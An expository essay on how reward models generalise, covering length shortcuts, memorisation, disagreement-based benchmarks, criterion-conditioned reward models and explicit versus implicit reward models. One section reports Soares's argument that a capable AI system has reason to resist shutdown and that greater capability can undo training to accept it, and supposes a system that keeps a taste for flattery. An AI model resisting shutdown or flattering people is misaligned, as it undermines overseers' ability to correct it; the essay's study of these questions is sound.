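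Length accounts for some of the shortcut. The better answer is the longer one in 31.5 percent of POVID's training pairs and 67.8 percent of RLHF-V's. Always picking the shorter answer would therefore be right on at most 68.5 percent of the POVID pairs and 32.2 percent of the RLHF-V pairs. Text-only models remained accurate within their own datasets even after the researchers balanced the lengths of better and worse answers, so the models must also have been using subtler patterns.

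If the three datasets don't share a single objective, part of the 23-point drop comes from differences in their labels rather than from a failure to generalise. Suppose a panel relabels pairs by its own standard and agrees with 95 percent of the labels in one dataset and 80 percent in another. A reward model that had learned the panel's standard perfectly would score 15 points lower on the second dataset without making any mistake by that standard. Having one panel relabel a sample from each dataset would show how much of the drop could come from the labels.

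### Length, authorship and annotators

Differences between datasets are easier to exploit than they look, because they include who wrote the responses and who labelled them. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same small reward model 25 times on different subsets of users' preferences, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and held out for 5. They measured each pair's counterfactual memorisation, which is the model's average probability of ordering the pair correctly when it was in the training data minus the average when it was held out. If those averages are 0.9 and 0.6, the pair's counterfactual memorisation is 0.3.

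In both of Verhoeven and colleagues' datasets, the target is the preference of the user who took part in the conversation. In PRISM, which has responses from 21 language models, the reward model's performance depended most on which model wrote the response. When a user rejected a response from a generally well-liked model, the reward model did moderately worse if it had trained on that pair and much worse if it hadn't. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that it had associated the styles of certain language models with user approval and memorised the exceptions. This association is useful within PRISM because users did tend to prefer those models, but a developer who applies the reward model to a new language model has much less reason to trust the association.

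In the second dataset, the reward model's accuracy dropped sharply on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. These users did not differ from the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, but almost all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave. Verhoeven and colleagues take this as evidence that the reward model memorised a trait of the group, which is a weaker claim than that it memorised individual annotators. These users may also have wanted different things from a response, in which case their labels would express a different target and the reward model's lower accuracy would partly measure that difference.

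The study also found that reward models rely too heavily on simple features, including length and compliance with the request, when they score unseen pairs. The usual remedy for a preference for long responses is to penalise length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried this while training a small Llama model with a published reward model. They subtracted 4 or 8 points from a response's score for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words). With the smaller penalty, a 300-token response ranks above a 100-token one only if its original score is more than 8 points higher.

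With the length penalty, responses became shorter, as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Measuring only length would have missed both changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. In runs without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

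Lamparth and colleagues prove that accuracy on a fixed test set cannot distinguish removing a bias from shifting it to another feature, even if the true reward of every response in the set is known. Two adjusted reward models can give the same scores on the test set but different scores on the responses that a policy later learns to write. Evaluating the trained policy's own responses, and tracking several of their features at once, can distinguish the two cases. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported the evidence needed to do this.

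### Choosing pairs by disagreement

Luo and colleagues also distrust fixed test sets. Their method, Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions (PMDC), builds a test from the pairs on which two reward models disagree most. They took 1,000 prompts from six existing benchmarks, rewrote them so that the reward models were less likely to have seen them, and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models.

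Ten reward models scored all the responses. The researchers rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 and, for every two reward models A and B, looked for the pairs of responses with the largest value of

| [A(first) − A(second)] − [B(first) − B(second)] |.

If reward model A scores two responses 0.8 and 0.3 while reward model B scores them 0.4 and 0.7, the differences are 0.5 and −0.3, and the discrepancy is the gap between them, 0.8. Ten reward models form 45 pairings, and for each pairing the researchers kept the ten pairs of responses with the largest discrepancies, 450 in all. An outside judge, called the oracle, then chose the better response in each pair. A reward model wins a comparison when its preference matches the oracle's and its opponent's doesn't, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the wins into a ranking.

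The oracle, which supplies the target, is Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic. It is prompted to consider seven qualities, including accuracy, conciseness and depth, and to look for the best balance between information and readability. On a sample of 200 pairs, its verdicts matched those of the majority of three human researchers 94.5 percent of the time, and two other language models gave nearly the same verdicts.

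The human check is more valuable because language models can agree with each other for bad reasons. Gehrmann had two reasoning models judge whether source articles supported their summaries. The models agreed 89 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for human raters, but both were less accurate than an older metric trained specifically for the task. He infers that the models relied on similar features.

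PMDC ranks reward models substantially differently from RewardBench 2, a fixed benchmark. The difference is most striking for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which came last under PMDC, agreeing with the oracle on 24.9 percent of its disputed pairs, but ranked much higher on RewardBench 2. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how robust such a model is. But PMDC changes both the pairs and the source of the labels, so the model may have done worse because the pairs were harder for it or because Claude's standard differs from the benchmark's. Having Claude relabel the RewardBench 2 pairs would help separate these explanations.

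The figure of 24.9 percent is also a relative score rather than an accuracy in the usual sense. When two reward models disagree on a pair, exactly one of them agrees with the oracle, so the average agreement must be about 50 percent however good or bad the models are. The ten published figures do average 49.9 percent. PMDC can therefore show which of two models agrees with the oracle more often on disputed pairs, but not how well either generalises overall. It also misses any mistake that all ten models share, because it only tests pairs on which models disagree.

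One published case shows how much the ranking depends on the oracle's preferences. The prompt asks what will happen if one lemming jumps off a cliff. Both responses explain that lemming mass suicide is a myth and trace it to the same Disney film. A Skywork reward model favoured the shorter response, while Claude favoured the more comprehensive one. Luo and colleagues list the case as an example of length bias, but the Skywork model's choice would have been correct if the target were a brief and correct answer.

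### Best-of-n and pairwise tests

Even with the target settled, a conclusion about generalisation can depend on the form of the test. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies generative reward models, which write a critique of two responses before naming the better one. The common way to train such a model for several domains is to mix the data and reward correct verdicts. *RM-OPD* instead trains a separate teacher for each of mathematics, code and safety. A single student model then writes critiques, and the teacher for the relevant domain guides it word by word.

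What makes a response better differs between the three domains. The teachers' criteria are valid derivations in mathematics, working programs in code, and avoiding both harmful help and needless refusals in safety. With mixed training, mathematics accuracy fell by 2.96 points after safety data was added, compared with 0.97 points with the new method.

Su and colleagues also tested both models on creative writing, which neither had trained on, using an existing benchmark's labels as the target. RM-OPD did better than the model with mixed training at best-of-n selection, where the model must identify the best of several responses (52.32 percent against 47.02 percent), but worse at pairwise comparison (64.96 percent against 67.72 percent). Which model appears to generalise better therefore depends on which test is used.

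An invented example shows how this can happen with identical labels. Two reward models each rank ten sets of four responses, and every set has one best response. Model A ranks the best response first in five sets and third in the other five. Model B ranks it first in four sets and second in the other six.

| | Best response ranked first | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 of 10 sets (50%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
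| Model B | 4 of 10 sets (40%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |

Model A is the better choice for best-of-n selection, and Model B for labelling pairs to train another model. Su and colleagues found gaps of only a few points, each on a single subset, so the gaps don't establish which model judges creative writing better for either purpose.

### Measurement invariance

Psychometricians, who study how tests measure abilities and attitudes, have a name for what a developer would like to find when a reward model moves between domains. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same true ability have the same chance of any given score, whichever group they belong to. For a reward model, the counterpart of ability is the quality of an output, and the groups can be domains:

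P(score | quality, domain) = P(score | quality).

An arithmetic test of long word problems violates this condition if pupils who are still learning English score lower than equally numerate native speakers. The test partly measures reading, so a gap between the two groups' average scores doesn't show a gap in arithmetic.

Raw scores from a reward model trained on pairs can meet this condition only by luck, because adding a constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change how well the model fits the training data. A fairer test would use the difference between two scores for the same prompt. A researcher could collect chat pairs and Python pairs in which 80 percent of judges prefer one response to the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a score difference of ln 4, or about 1.39, in both domains.

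Suppose the reward model's average score difference is 1.39 on the chat pairs but only 0.41 on the Python pairs, where it predicts that 60 percent of judges would prefer the better program. Its pairwise accuracy could still be 100 percent in both domains, but a policy trained on these scores would learn much more about chat than about Python. With a drift penalty β of 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better chat response by e^(1.39/0.5), or about 16, and the odds of the better program by only about 2.25.

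Gehrmann points out that benchmarks of reward models report how often a model picks the best output, but not whether its scores are calibrated. He argues that reward models do the same job as evaluation metrics, the programs researchers use to grade translations or summaries, and fail in the same ways. Both score outputs, and both can depend on superficial features. Yet citations between the two fields make up less than a tenth of the total. In one of his experiments, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters chose the better of two translations into Chinese 86 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4o. For translations from Chinese into English, the metric was right 59 percent of the time and GPT-4o 77 percent. Human ratings were the target in both directions, so the metric's reliability depended on the language.

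Testing for invariance is harder when there is no agreed measure of quality. An 80 percent majority might prefer one chat reply to another because it is much more useful, but prefer one program to another only because it is tidier. Psychometricians usually can't observe ability directly either, so they infer it from several indicators. They check first that the indicators vary together in the same pattern in every group, then that each indicator is as strongly related to ability in one group as in another, and finally that people of equal ability get the same average score on each indicator whichever group they belong to.

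For a reward model meant to measure helpfulness, the indicators might be users' ratings, experts' ratings and whether users later repeat a question. To connect the chat and Python scales, at least one indicator would have to measure helpfulness equally well in both, and the researcher would have to justify that assumption with knowledge of the users and their tasks.

A brevity reward fails the first check because a researcher can't select a text and an image of equal brevity and test whether the reward model scores them alike. In ordinary text, byte count, the number of things mentioned and reading time could all indicate a single underlying length, but they diverge in images such as the canvas and the crowd.

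## Giving the reward model its criterion as an input

A developer who can't rely on training data to settle what brevity means can write it down instead. An ordinary reward model computes r(x, y) from a prompt x and an output y, so its weights alone determine what it rewards. A criterion-conditioned reward model computes r(c, x, y), where the criterion c states in words what to reward. It may have to reverse its ranking of two replies when the criterion changes from "prefer the shorter answer" to "prefer the more thorough answer".

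The target becomes a family of rankings T_c, one for each criterion c, and accuracy becomes acc(r, T_c, D). Generalising then means ordering pairs correctly under criteria that were not in training, in domains that were not in training, or both. The scores still have no fixed zero, so a response that scores 4 under "be brief" and 2 under "be thorough" is not necessarily more brief than thorough.

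### Where the errors come from

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that human annotators typically agree on only about 65 percent of preference pairs, and attributes much of the disagreement to missing context. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor or a patient asked it, and the prompt often leaves this out.

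They split a reward model's error accordingly. Let c be the right criterion and ĉ the one that the reward model receives. Write Δ_c for the true difference in value between two responses under c, and Δ̂_c and Δ̂_ĉ for the reward model's score differences under each criterion. Then

|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

Suppose a doctor asks about a drug, and the technical answer is 2 points better than the plain one for a doctor. If the reward model were given the correct criterion, which is usefulness to a doctor, it would score the technical answer 1.5 points higher. But it is given the criterion for a patient, and it scores the plain answer 1 point higher. The total error is 3 points, of which 0.5 comes from inaccurate scoring under the correct criterion and 2.5 from being given the wrong one.

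The 0.5 could have two causes. The reward model may have misinterpreted "for a doctor", or it may have interpreted the phrase correctly but wrongly estimated how technical the answer was. The inequality doesn't distinguish between these causes, but some experiments do.

Pitis and colleagues gave reward models a criterion that told them to rate poor responses higher. Without a criterion, the 13-billion-parameter reward model UltraRM agreed with users' choices on 77.1 percent of pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Reversing its rankings to follow the new criterion would have lowered agreement to about 23 percent, but agreement fell only to 71.9 percent. UltraRM could evidently judge the responses, so it failed mostly because it disregarded the criterion.

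Results on the same dataset show that a reward model's agreement with users depends on having the right criterion. The paper's own context-aware reward model agreed with users on 77.2 percent of the pairs without a criterion. When GPT-4 guessed a criterion from the prompt and the two responses, agreement was 78.1 percent. When GPT-4 also saw which response the user had chosen, agreement was 90.9 percent. Some of that gain may come from criteria that revealed the user's choice, so it is an upper estimate of the benefit of better criteria.

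To test whether reward models use a criterion at all, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of responses whose ranking reverses when the criterion changes. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one response is better if the criterion asks for nutritional facts and history, and the other is better if it asks about the effect on the food industry. Judging general quality doesn't help with these pairs, and every model scored about 50 percent without the criterion. With it, UltraRM reached 87.6 percent and GPT-4 Turbo 90.1 percent. People agreed with the labels on 97 of 100 pairs, though the researchers say they made the pairs rather easy to avoid ambiguous ones.

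Their own model scored 98.5 percent, but it had trained on pairs of the same kind. On Multifaceted Bench, where other researchers had written the criteria as instructions to a chatbot, it scored 78.7 percent, compared with 67.9 percent for the model it started from. The Multifaceted Bench result is better evidence that it had learned to apply unfamiliar criteria.

### Preferences written into the prompt

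*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) defines generalisation as ranking responses correctly for users with different preferences. Its benchmark has 1,097 instances across chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each preference is stated in the prompt, as most users would state it, rather than in a separate criterion.

Each instance starts from an ordinary request. Language models write four responses to it in different styles, defined by five scales with five levels each: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Any two styles must be at least eight levels apart in total, so two that differ only in formality and conciseness must differ by four levels in each. Another language model then reads all four responses and writes a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that response is the right one. For a request to define "armed robbery", a terse and highly formal response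 gets a prompt asking for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one gets a prompt about explaining the term to teenagers at a safety workshop. Each prompt also gets two paraphrases, which makes 12 prompts per instance.

With this design, a reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way every time. Since each response is the right one for a quarter of the prompts, the model would score exactly 50 percent at comparing pairs and 25 percent at picking the best of four.

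Zhou and Li tested 24 configurations of reward models. The highest pairwise accuracy was 69.97 percent, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and the highest best-of-four accuracy was 49.27 percent, from a much larger language model prompted to rank the responses. So the best models do use the stated preference, but they pick the wrong response about half the time when choosing among four. The Skywork model that came last in Luo and colleagues' competition had a pairwise accuracy of 67.99 percent, within two points of the top. A model can evidently match a requested style relatively well even if it does badly when judged by Claude's idea of a good answer.

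The paraphrases test whether a reward model ranks responses the same way when a preference is reworded. The best Skywork model gave identical rankings for all three wordings 57.95 percent of the time. The large language model that was best at picking one response did so only 16.34 percent of the time. Consistency alone proves little, because a reward model that ignored the prompt would score 100 percent.

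Reasoning was the hardest domain for the best Skywork model, at 65.85 percent compared with 73.10 percent for chat. Zhou and Li checked that the mathematics and code were correct, so the responses differ only in style, and they suspect that derivations leave little room for style. If so, part of the gap exists because the reasoning pairs are harder to tell apart, and that part shouldn't count as a failure to transfer preferences from chat to mathematics.

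The labels are reliable only if the prompts, which language models wrote, actually favour one response. Two other models reviewed the items, a third model settled disagreements, and the researchers inspected 20% of the instances by hand. Measuring how often people pick the intended response would show how much of the 30-point shortfall is due to the reward models. The benchmark also covers only English text, so it tests a preference for conciseness but not how a reward model would apply that preference to a photograph.

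### Stated criteria for images, video and sound

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) supplies the criterion as a separate input and tests this approach on text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Its benchmark has 3,725 pairs across nine tasks. In one pair, about superposition in quantum physics, the technical answer is better if the criterion is formal definitions and equations, while the answer that uses a spinning coin as a comparison is better if the criterion is that a lay reader can picture the idea. Annotators could also declare a tie, as they did for two pictures of clay figures that both clearly looked like clay.

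Including ties, the most accurate model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 66.54 percent. Anthropic released it in 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about current systems. Accuracy varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o scored 78.18 percent when comparing texts, while its audio version scored 44.53 percent when comparing audio clips. The criteria are in English for both tasks, so the audio model probably had trouble judging the sounds rather than reading the criteria.

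Jin and colleagues also trained a reward model of their own, once on general preferences only and once with 69,000 additional examples that state a criterion. These are its accuracies in percent, including ties:

| Task | General preferences only | With stated criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Text from text | 54.9 | 75.3 |
| Text about an image | 49.8 | 60.2 |
| Text about a video | 64.8 | 68.9 |
| Text about a sound | 55.7 | 70.6 |
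| Image from text | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| Video from text | 61.1 | 64.1 |
| Sound from text | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| 3D object from text | 64.9 | 67.9 |
| Edited image | 53.7 | 59.0 |

Training on stated criteria raised accuracy by an average of 12 points for text outputs and 2 points for all other outputs. The most encouraging gain was for text about sounds, because none of the training examples with criteria involved sound. Accuracy did not improve for generated images, even though 17,000 of those examples involved them. This may be because many image criteria describe things that anyone who saw the prompt would want, such as a cup of beer appearing when the user asked for one. A reward model can often rank such pairs correctly without using the criterion.

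A reward model's accuracy on text is also a poor guide to its accuracy on generated images. Across the models that Jin and colleagues tested, accuracy on text correlated at 0.91 with accuracy on text about images, but at only 0.27 with accuracy on generated images.

### Closing a drawer

In robotics, the criterion is usually the name of the task. The reward model in *Rewarding DINO* takes camera images and a goal in words as input. The researchers chose training tasks that come in opposite versions, such as opening and closing a door, so that the same image should score high under one goal and low under the other. They left closing a drawer out of the training data. The data included opening a drawer, closing a door and closing a window, so only the combination of action and object was new.

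Rewording a familiar goal lowered pairwise accuracy by 0.002. The new combination lowered it to 0.51, but the ordering of states within a single run worsened less. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, fell from 0.82 to 0.47 overall and from 0.94 to 0.72 on runs by an expert policy. In one expert run, the predicted reward fell as the arm moved away from the drawer and peaked when the arm closed it, as someone who understood the goal would expect.

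The researchers attribute the drop to the simulator's reward for closing the drawer, which is mostly all or nothing. It stays near zero while a robot moves at random, whereas the model gives partial credit. This explanation is plausible for Kendall's tau but less convincing for pairwise accuracy, because their procedure for that measure excludes pairs whose true rewards are nearly equal. If they followed it here, the remaining pairs mostly compare a closed drawer with an open one, and a model that interpreted "close the drawer" correctly should have ranked far more than half of them right.

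### What the labels on ArmoRM's scores mean

Some reward models have their criteria built in. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, which gives each response 19 scores with labels such as helpfulness, honesty and safety. A small network sets the weight of each score in the total based on the prompt, so that safety can matter more for a dangerous question than for a mathematics problem. The labels should let a developer see why a response scored well.

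A label mostly reflects where the training ratings came from. ArmoRM has two helpfulness scores because Wang and colleagues combined eight datasets and chose to keep the helpfulness ratings from two of them separate. About 200 American annotators rated helpfulness in one dataset, and GPT-4 rated it in the other under different instructions. Other labels in the model card, *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, show their origins more clearly. The readability score is labelled "code-readability", so it comes from ratings of programs. Another score is called "prometheus-score" after its dataset, and the label doesn't name a quality.

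Each of these scores estimates what particular raters thought of particular responses. ArmoRM will return a code-readability score even for a love poem, and the label doesn't indicate that this is a new domain.

A label also can't show which features of a response produced the score. Wang and colleagues found that most of the 19 scores correlate strongly with verbosity. Before combining the scores, they subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each, chosen so that the correlation disappears on one reference dataset, but it may reappear on other data. Suppose a helpfulness score rises by 0.5 for each point of verbosity on the reference data, and the correction removes that much. If the score rises by only 0.1 per point on code, the corrected score falls by 0.4 per point there and penalises longer answers.

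ArmoRM's combined score reaches 89.0 percent on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 percent for the reward model it was built on. But this doesn't show that each individual score measures the quality it is named after, since a weighted sum can rank responses well even if its parts are mislabelled. Testing a label requires pairs of responses that differ in the labelled quality and are about equal in the others, for the same reason that Clymer and colleagues needed probing shifts. Ordinary human preferences are an especially poor test of the verbosity score, which should be higher for the longer answer even when people prefer the shorter one.

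Researchers already use the separate scores as if the labels were reliable. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trains policies on mixtures of two ArmoRM scores and evaluates them on five, including three not used in training, to simulate new preferences. It uses the scores from before the correction for verbosity. A policy that improves on an unseen score may therefore have satisfied a new preference, or it may have become wordier in a way that raises most of the scores.

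### Whether the puzzle has only moved

One objection to giving a reward model its criterion as an input is that the developer gains nothing. The words "be brief" don't settle whether the blank canvas or the crowd is the briefer image, so the network still has to extend "brief" from text to photographs. Previously it did this implicitly, through whatever it learned from short and long texts, and now it does so when it processes the criterion.

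The objection is clearest in a limiting case from Pitis and colleagues, where the criterion is "The preferred response is" followed by the response itself. The reward model can hardly go wrong, but whoever writes the criterion must already know the best response, so the whole difficulty now lies in choosing the criterion. "Prefer the image with fewer uncompressed bytes" is a milder example. A program can apply it perfectly because the developer has already decided what "be brief" left open.

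Still, stating the criterion in words helps, because people can read it. When a reward model is trained on short text, the way it will judge images is hidden in its weights, and nobody can check whether people would judge them the same way until the model has scored some. With a stated criterion, the developer can run the agreement test described earlier before the model scores any images, by giving people the criterion and pairs of images. If people agree, their ranking is the target. Kripke's sceptic would reply that any clarification can also be read in many ways, but measurement only requires people to apply it in the same way.

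If they don't agree, the developer can reword the criterion. For example, "A viewer should be able to take it in within five seconds" applies to text, images and speech, and a researcher can check it with a stopwatch. "Use at most 100 words" is just as precise but doesn't apply to a photograph without a caption, so the same question would come up again in the next new domain.

The remaining option is to decline, as Jin and colleagues did while building their benchmark. They discarded 23 percent of the items because the criteria were invalid, then another 15 percent because the annotators' preferences conflicted. Over a third of the items therefore had no usable target, even though people had written the criteria for those specific prompts with the prompts in front of them. The published accuracies cover only the items they kept. A reward model in use would also receive criteria like the discarded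 ones and would still return a score.

Reward models are bad at noticing when a criterion doesn't apply. Pitis and colleagues gave them a criterion that asked for nonsensical responses and random ratings, so agreement with the original labels should have been about 50 percent. One reward model still agreed with the labels on 80.8 percent of the pairs in one dataset, as if it had been given no criterion. Allowing ties doesn't solve this, because a tie means that two outputs satisfy the criterion equally, not that the criterion doesn't apply.

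A benchmark could directly measure when a reward model declines to answer. Suppose people agree on which image is briefer in 60 of 100 pairs and say the question makes no sense for the other 40. A reward model that can decline answers 55 of the 60, getting 50 right, and also answers 15 of the 40. It is right on 91 percent of the 55, but it answers 38 percent of the questions it should have declined. Ordinary pairwise accuracy would not count these errors because those pairs have no correct answer to compare with the model's.

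The reply works less well for outputs that people can't judge, such as a program too long to review. People can test how a reward model applies the criterion "no security holes" to shorter programs, but those tests don't show whether it applies the criterion the same way to longer ones.

Agreement about a criterion also doesn't show that it was the right one to give. A developer writes the criterion with certain outputs in mind, much as Alice wrote her reward for dirt and grass without thinking of lava. A five-second rule that worked well for emails would favour the 48 MB canvas, even if the developer wanted images to be brief in order to save storage.

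## Whether reward models generalise further than policies

To make a system work in a new domain, a developer can use the existing policy or train a new one with the reward model. Training a new policy makes sense if reward models generalise further from their training data than policies do. Researchers who worry about advanced AI debate a broader version of this question, whether a system's abilities or its good aims will generalise better outside training.

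### The dispute

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued in 2022 that an AI system's capabilities generalise better than its alignment, which is its tendency to pursue what its developers intended. He expects some system to become very good at subjects far from its training, such as bioengineering, and the methods that had kept it under control to fail at the same time.

Soares's main reason is that a system learns the same lessons about thinking accurately from very different training tasks, because the same logic underlies all of them. It can use those lessons to pursue almost any goal, and nothing comparable pulls its goal towards the one its developers wanted. Soares compares this to evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, which led them to pass on their genes. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they kept those desires and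 invented condoms. He adds that a capable system has a reason to avoid being shut down whatever its goal is, so becoming more capable can undo its training to accept shutdown.

The opposite argument starts from an aside in *RLHF Workflow*, which conjectures that the reward model "usually generalizes better" than the policy. Dong and colleagues suggested this to explain why a policy improves when a reward model labels its new responses, even though no human has judged them, but they did not test it. Their example was a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, whose labels helped produce a policy with a win rate of 26.4 percent on a chatbot benchmark. This shows that a small preference model can be useful, but it doesn't compare how far the preference model and the policy generalise.

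Some people use the conjecture that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about to make a broader argument that alignment generalises further than capabilities. They point out that developers can often get a useful reward model by adding a single layer to a language model, which suggests that the language model already represents much of what people value. But the added layer takes the output of the whole network as its input, so its size doesn't show how much computation judging takes.

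They also argue that a reward model can handle uncertainty by giving unfamiliar outcomes a low score, while a policy in an unfamiliar situation still has to act and may need to explore. Low scores may make a reward safer to optimise, but they don't make it more accurate. If every unfamiliar output gets the same low score, every pair of them is a tie and pairwise accuracy is 50 percent.

Theoretical computer science offers stronger support, since checking a proof is generally thought to be easier than finding one. However, a proof checker has fixed rules for what counts as a proof, and there may be no such rules for judging whether an outcome is good.

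The other two reasons concern people. The first is that most human problems seem to come from not knowing what we want or being unable to get it, and few from mistaking bad outcomes for good ones. The second is that young children know what they like in new situations long before they can bring it about. But a child who dislikes a new food is not estimating anyone else's taste, so the child's reaction is closer to a specification than to an estimate.

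Those who side with Soares reply that feedback from the world corrects a system's mistakes of ability but not its mistakes of value. Suppose training leaves a system with a habit of guessing that logarithms start with the digit 2. Its code will give wrong answers, and it can track down the error. If training instead leaves it with a taste for flattery mixed in with its kindness, it can judge that taste only by its own values, and may see nothing to fix.

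Part of the disagreement is about what "generalises further" means. Some people who say that alignment generalises further mean that developers get more of it for less work, because there is so much text about human values to learn from. Critics object that the phrase should mean holding up further from the training data. They add that knowing what people value is just part of knowing about the world, and doesn't imply acting on those values, since a con man may understand exactly what his victim wants and still cheat him.

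Soares therefore treats a language model's good answers to moral questions as little evidence either way. His claim could be true even if reward models were always more accurate than policies, because a policy can pursue something that an accurate reward model would score badly.

### Putting a judge and a policy on one scale

The narrower conjecture, that reward models generalise further than policies, is easier to test, but both must be measured against the same target, on the same new inputs and on the same scale. Suppose a reward model orders 70 percent of pairs of programs correctly and a policy writes a working program 40 percent of the time. Random guessing would order 50 percent of the pairs correctly, while random text would almost never be a working program, so the two figures don't show which has generalised further.

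A researcher can compare a reward model with a policy by looking only at outputs. The researcher scores the policy's own outputs under the target, then does the same for outputs that the reward model selects or trains another policy to produce. Alternatively, the researcher can treat the policy as a reward model, using the probabilities it gives to responses.

This second approach comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO). Write π for the trained policy and π₀ for the model it started from, with β again the strength of the drift penalty. In these symbols, the optimal policy for a reward r is

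π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β ln Z(x).

Dropping the last term, which is only a per-prompt offset, leaves the policy's implicit reward,

r_implicit(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the probability of response A from 0.001 to 0.003 and lowers that of response B from 0.02 to 0.01. The implicit reward is 0.1 × ln 3 ≈ 0.11 for A and 0.1 × ln 0.5 ≈ −0.07 for B. The policy therefore ranks A above B when used as a judge, although it is still more than three times as likely to write B.

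Researchers call an ordinary reward model, such as the one for InstructGPT, explicit. They can train explicit and implicit models from the same language model, on the same pairs and with the same loss, so comparisons between them are unusually well controlled.

### Explicit and implicit reward models on new data

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared explicit and implicit reward models, using language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The two were about equally good on familiar data, where the explicit model was ahead in 52 percent of experiments. On unfamiliar data, it was ahead in more than 90 percent. Across five settings, the implicit models were less accurate by 3 percent on average and by 7 percent at most.

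Many of the unfamiliar pairs came from other datasets with their own labels, so part of any drop in accuracy could come from a change in what the labels measure. The implicit model also did worse in two controlled tests that reduce this problem. In one, the training data were summaries of Reddit posts and the test data were summaries of news articles, all judged by the same labellers. In the other, Lin and colleagues kept the prompts, replaced the responses with those of a newer language model, and had GPT-4 label them by the original dataset's procedure.

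They also used each kind of reward model to label responses for two more rounds of policy training. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1 percent to 13.9 percent with the explicit reward model's labels and to 11.1 percent with the implicit one's. Zhou and Li later found the same ordering on their benchmark of stated preferences, where explicit reward models beat DPO policies built on the same language model.

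The gap is not universal, though. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* distinguishes a change of wording from a change of subject. The researchers trained both kinds of reward model from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, once on general chat and once on mathematics. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
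|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Chat, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The answer also depends on whether generalising better means being more accurate in the new domain or losing less accuracy when moving to it. When the researchers reworded or translated the chat responses, the explicit models remained more accurate, but they lost 8.7 points while the implicit models lost only 4.4. By the second standard, the implicit models generalised better.

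The researchers explain the trouble with new wording by what a training step does to a response that was not in the training data. For an explicit model whose underlying network stays fixed, the change in that response's score is proportional to

h · (h⁺ − h⁻),

where h is the network's internal representation of the response, and h⁺ and h⁻ are its representations of the chosen and rejected responses in the training pair. The score rises if the new response resembles the chosen one more than the rejected one. Because these representations tend to reflect meaning, a paraphrase of a good answer usually gains as well.

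An implicit model can raise its reward for a response only by making those particular words more probable. If it learns to start with "Yes", it has less probability left for "Absolutely", although both express agreement. In one experiment, researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained implicit and explicit models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of model ordered every original pair correctly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit models were right about 2 percent of the time.

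This explanation is convincing for changes of wording. For changes of subject, it predicts that explicit models should lose their advantage, but it doesn't explain why implicit models trained on chat were 10 points better on mathematics and code. The researchers leave the cause open. The similar results after training on mathematics are also weaker evidence than they look, because both kinds of model scored close to chance on chat and code. None of this contradicts Lin and colleagues, who left code and reasoning to later work.

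### Whether judging is easier than producing

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* gives evidence that implicit models can recognise good responses without learning to write them, so the difficulty of writing them does not seem to explain why implicit models are weaker than explicit ones. The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. Checking such a route is easy, but computer scientists widely believe that finding one is hard. The implicit models distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 98.0 percent for the explicit models, but could not produce any valid routes.

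This is possible because the implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed rather than how large it is. The paper proves that a policy's implicit reward can put every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). When δ equals β, that limit is about 2.7, so a model that initially found a valid route once in a trillion attempts would still find almost none, even though its implicit reward could rank every valid route above every invalid one.

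A comparison of explicit and implicit reward models therefore measures only how accurately each one scores outputs. An implicit reward model's accuracy can be nearly perfect even when the outputs it generates as a policy are useless.

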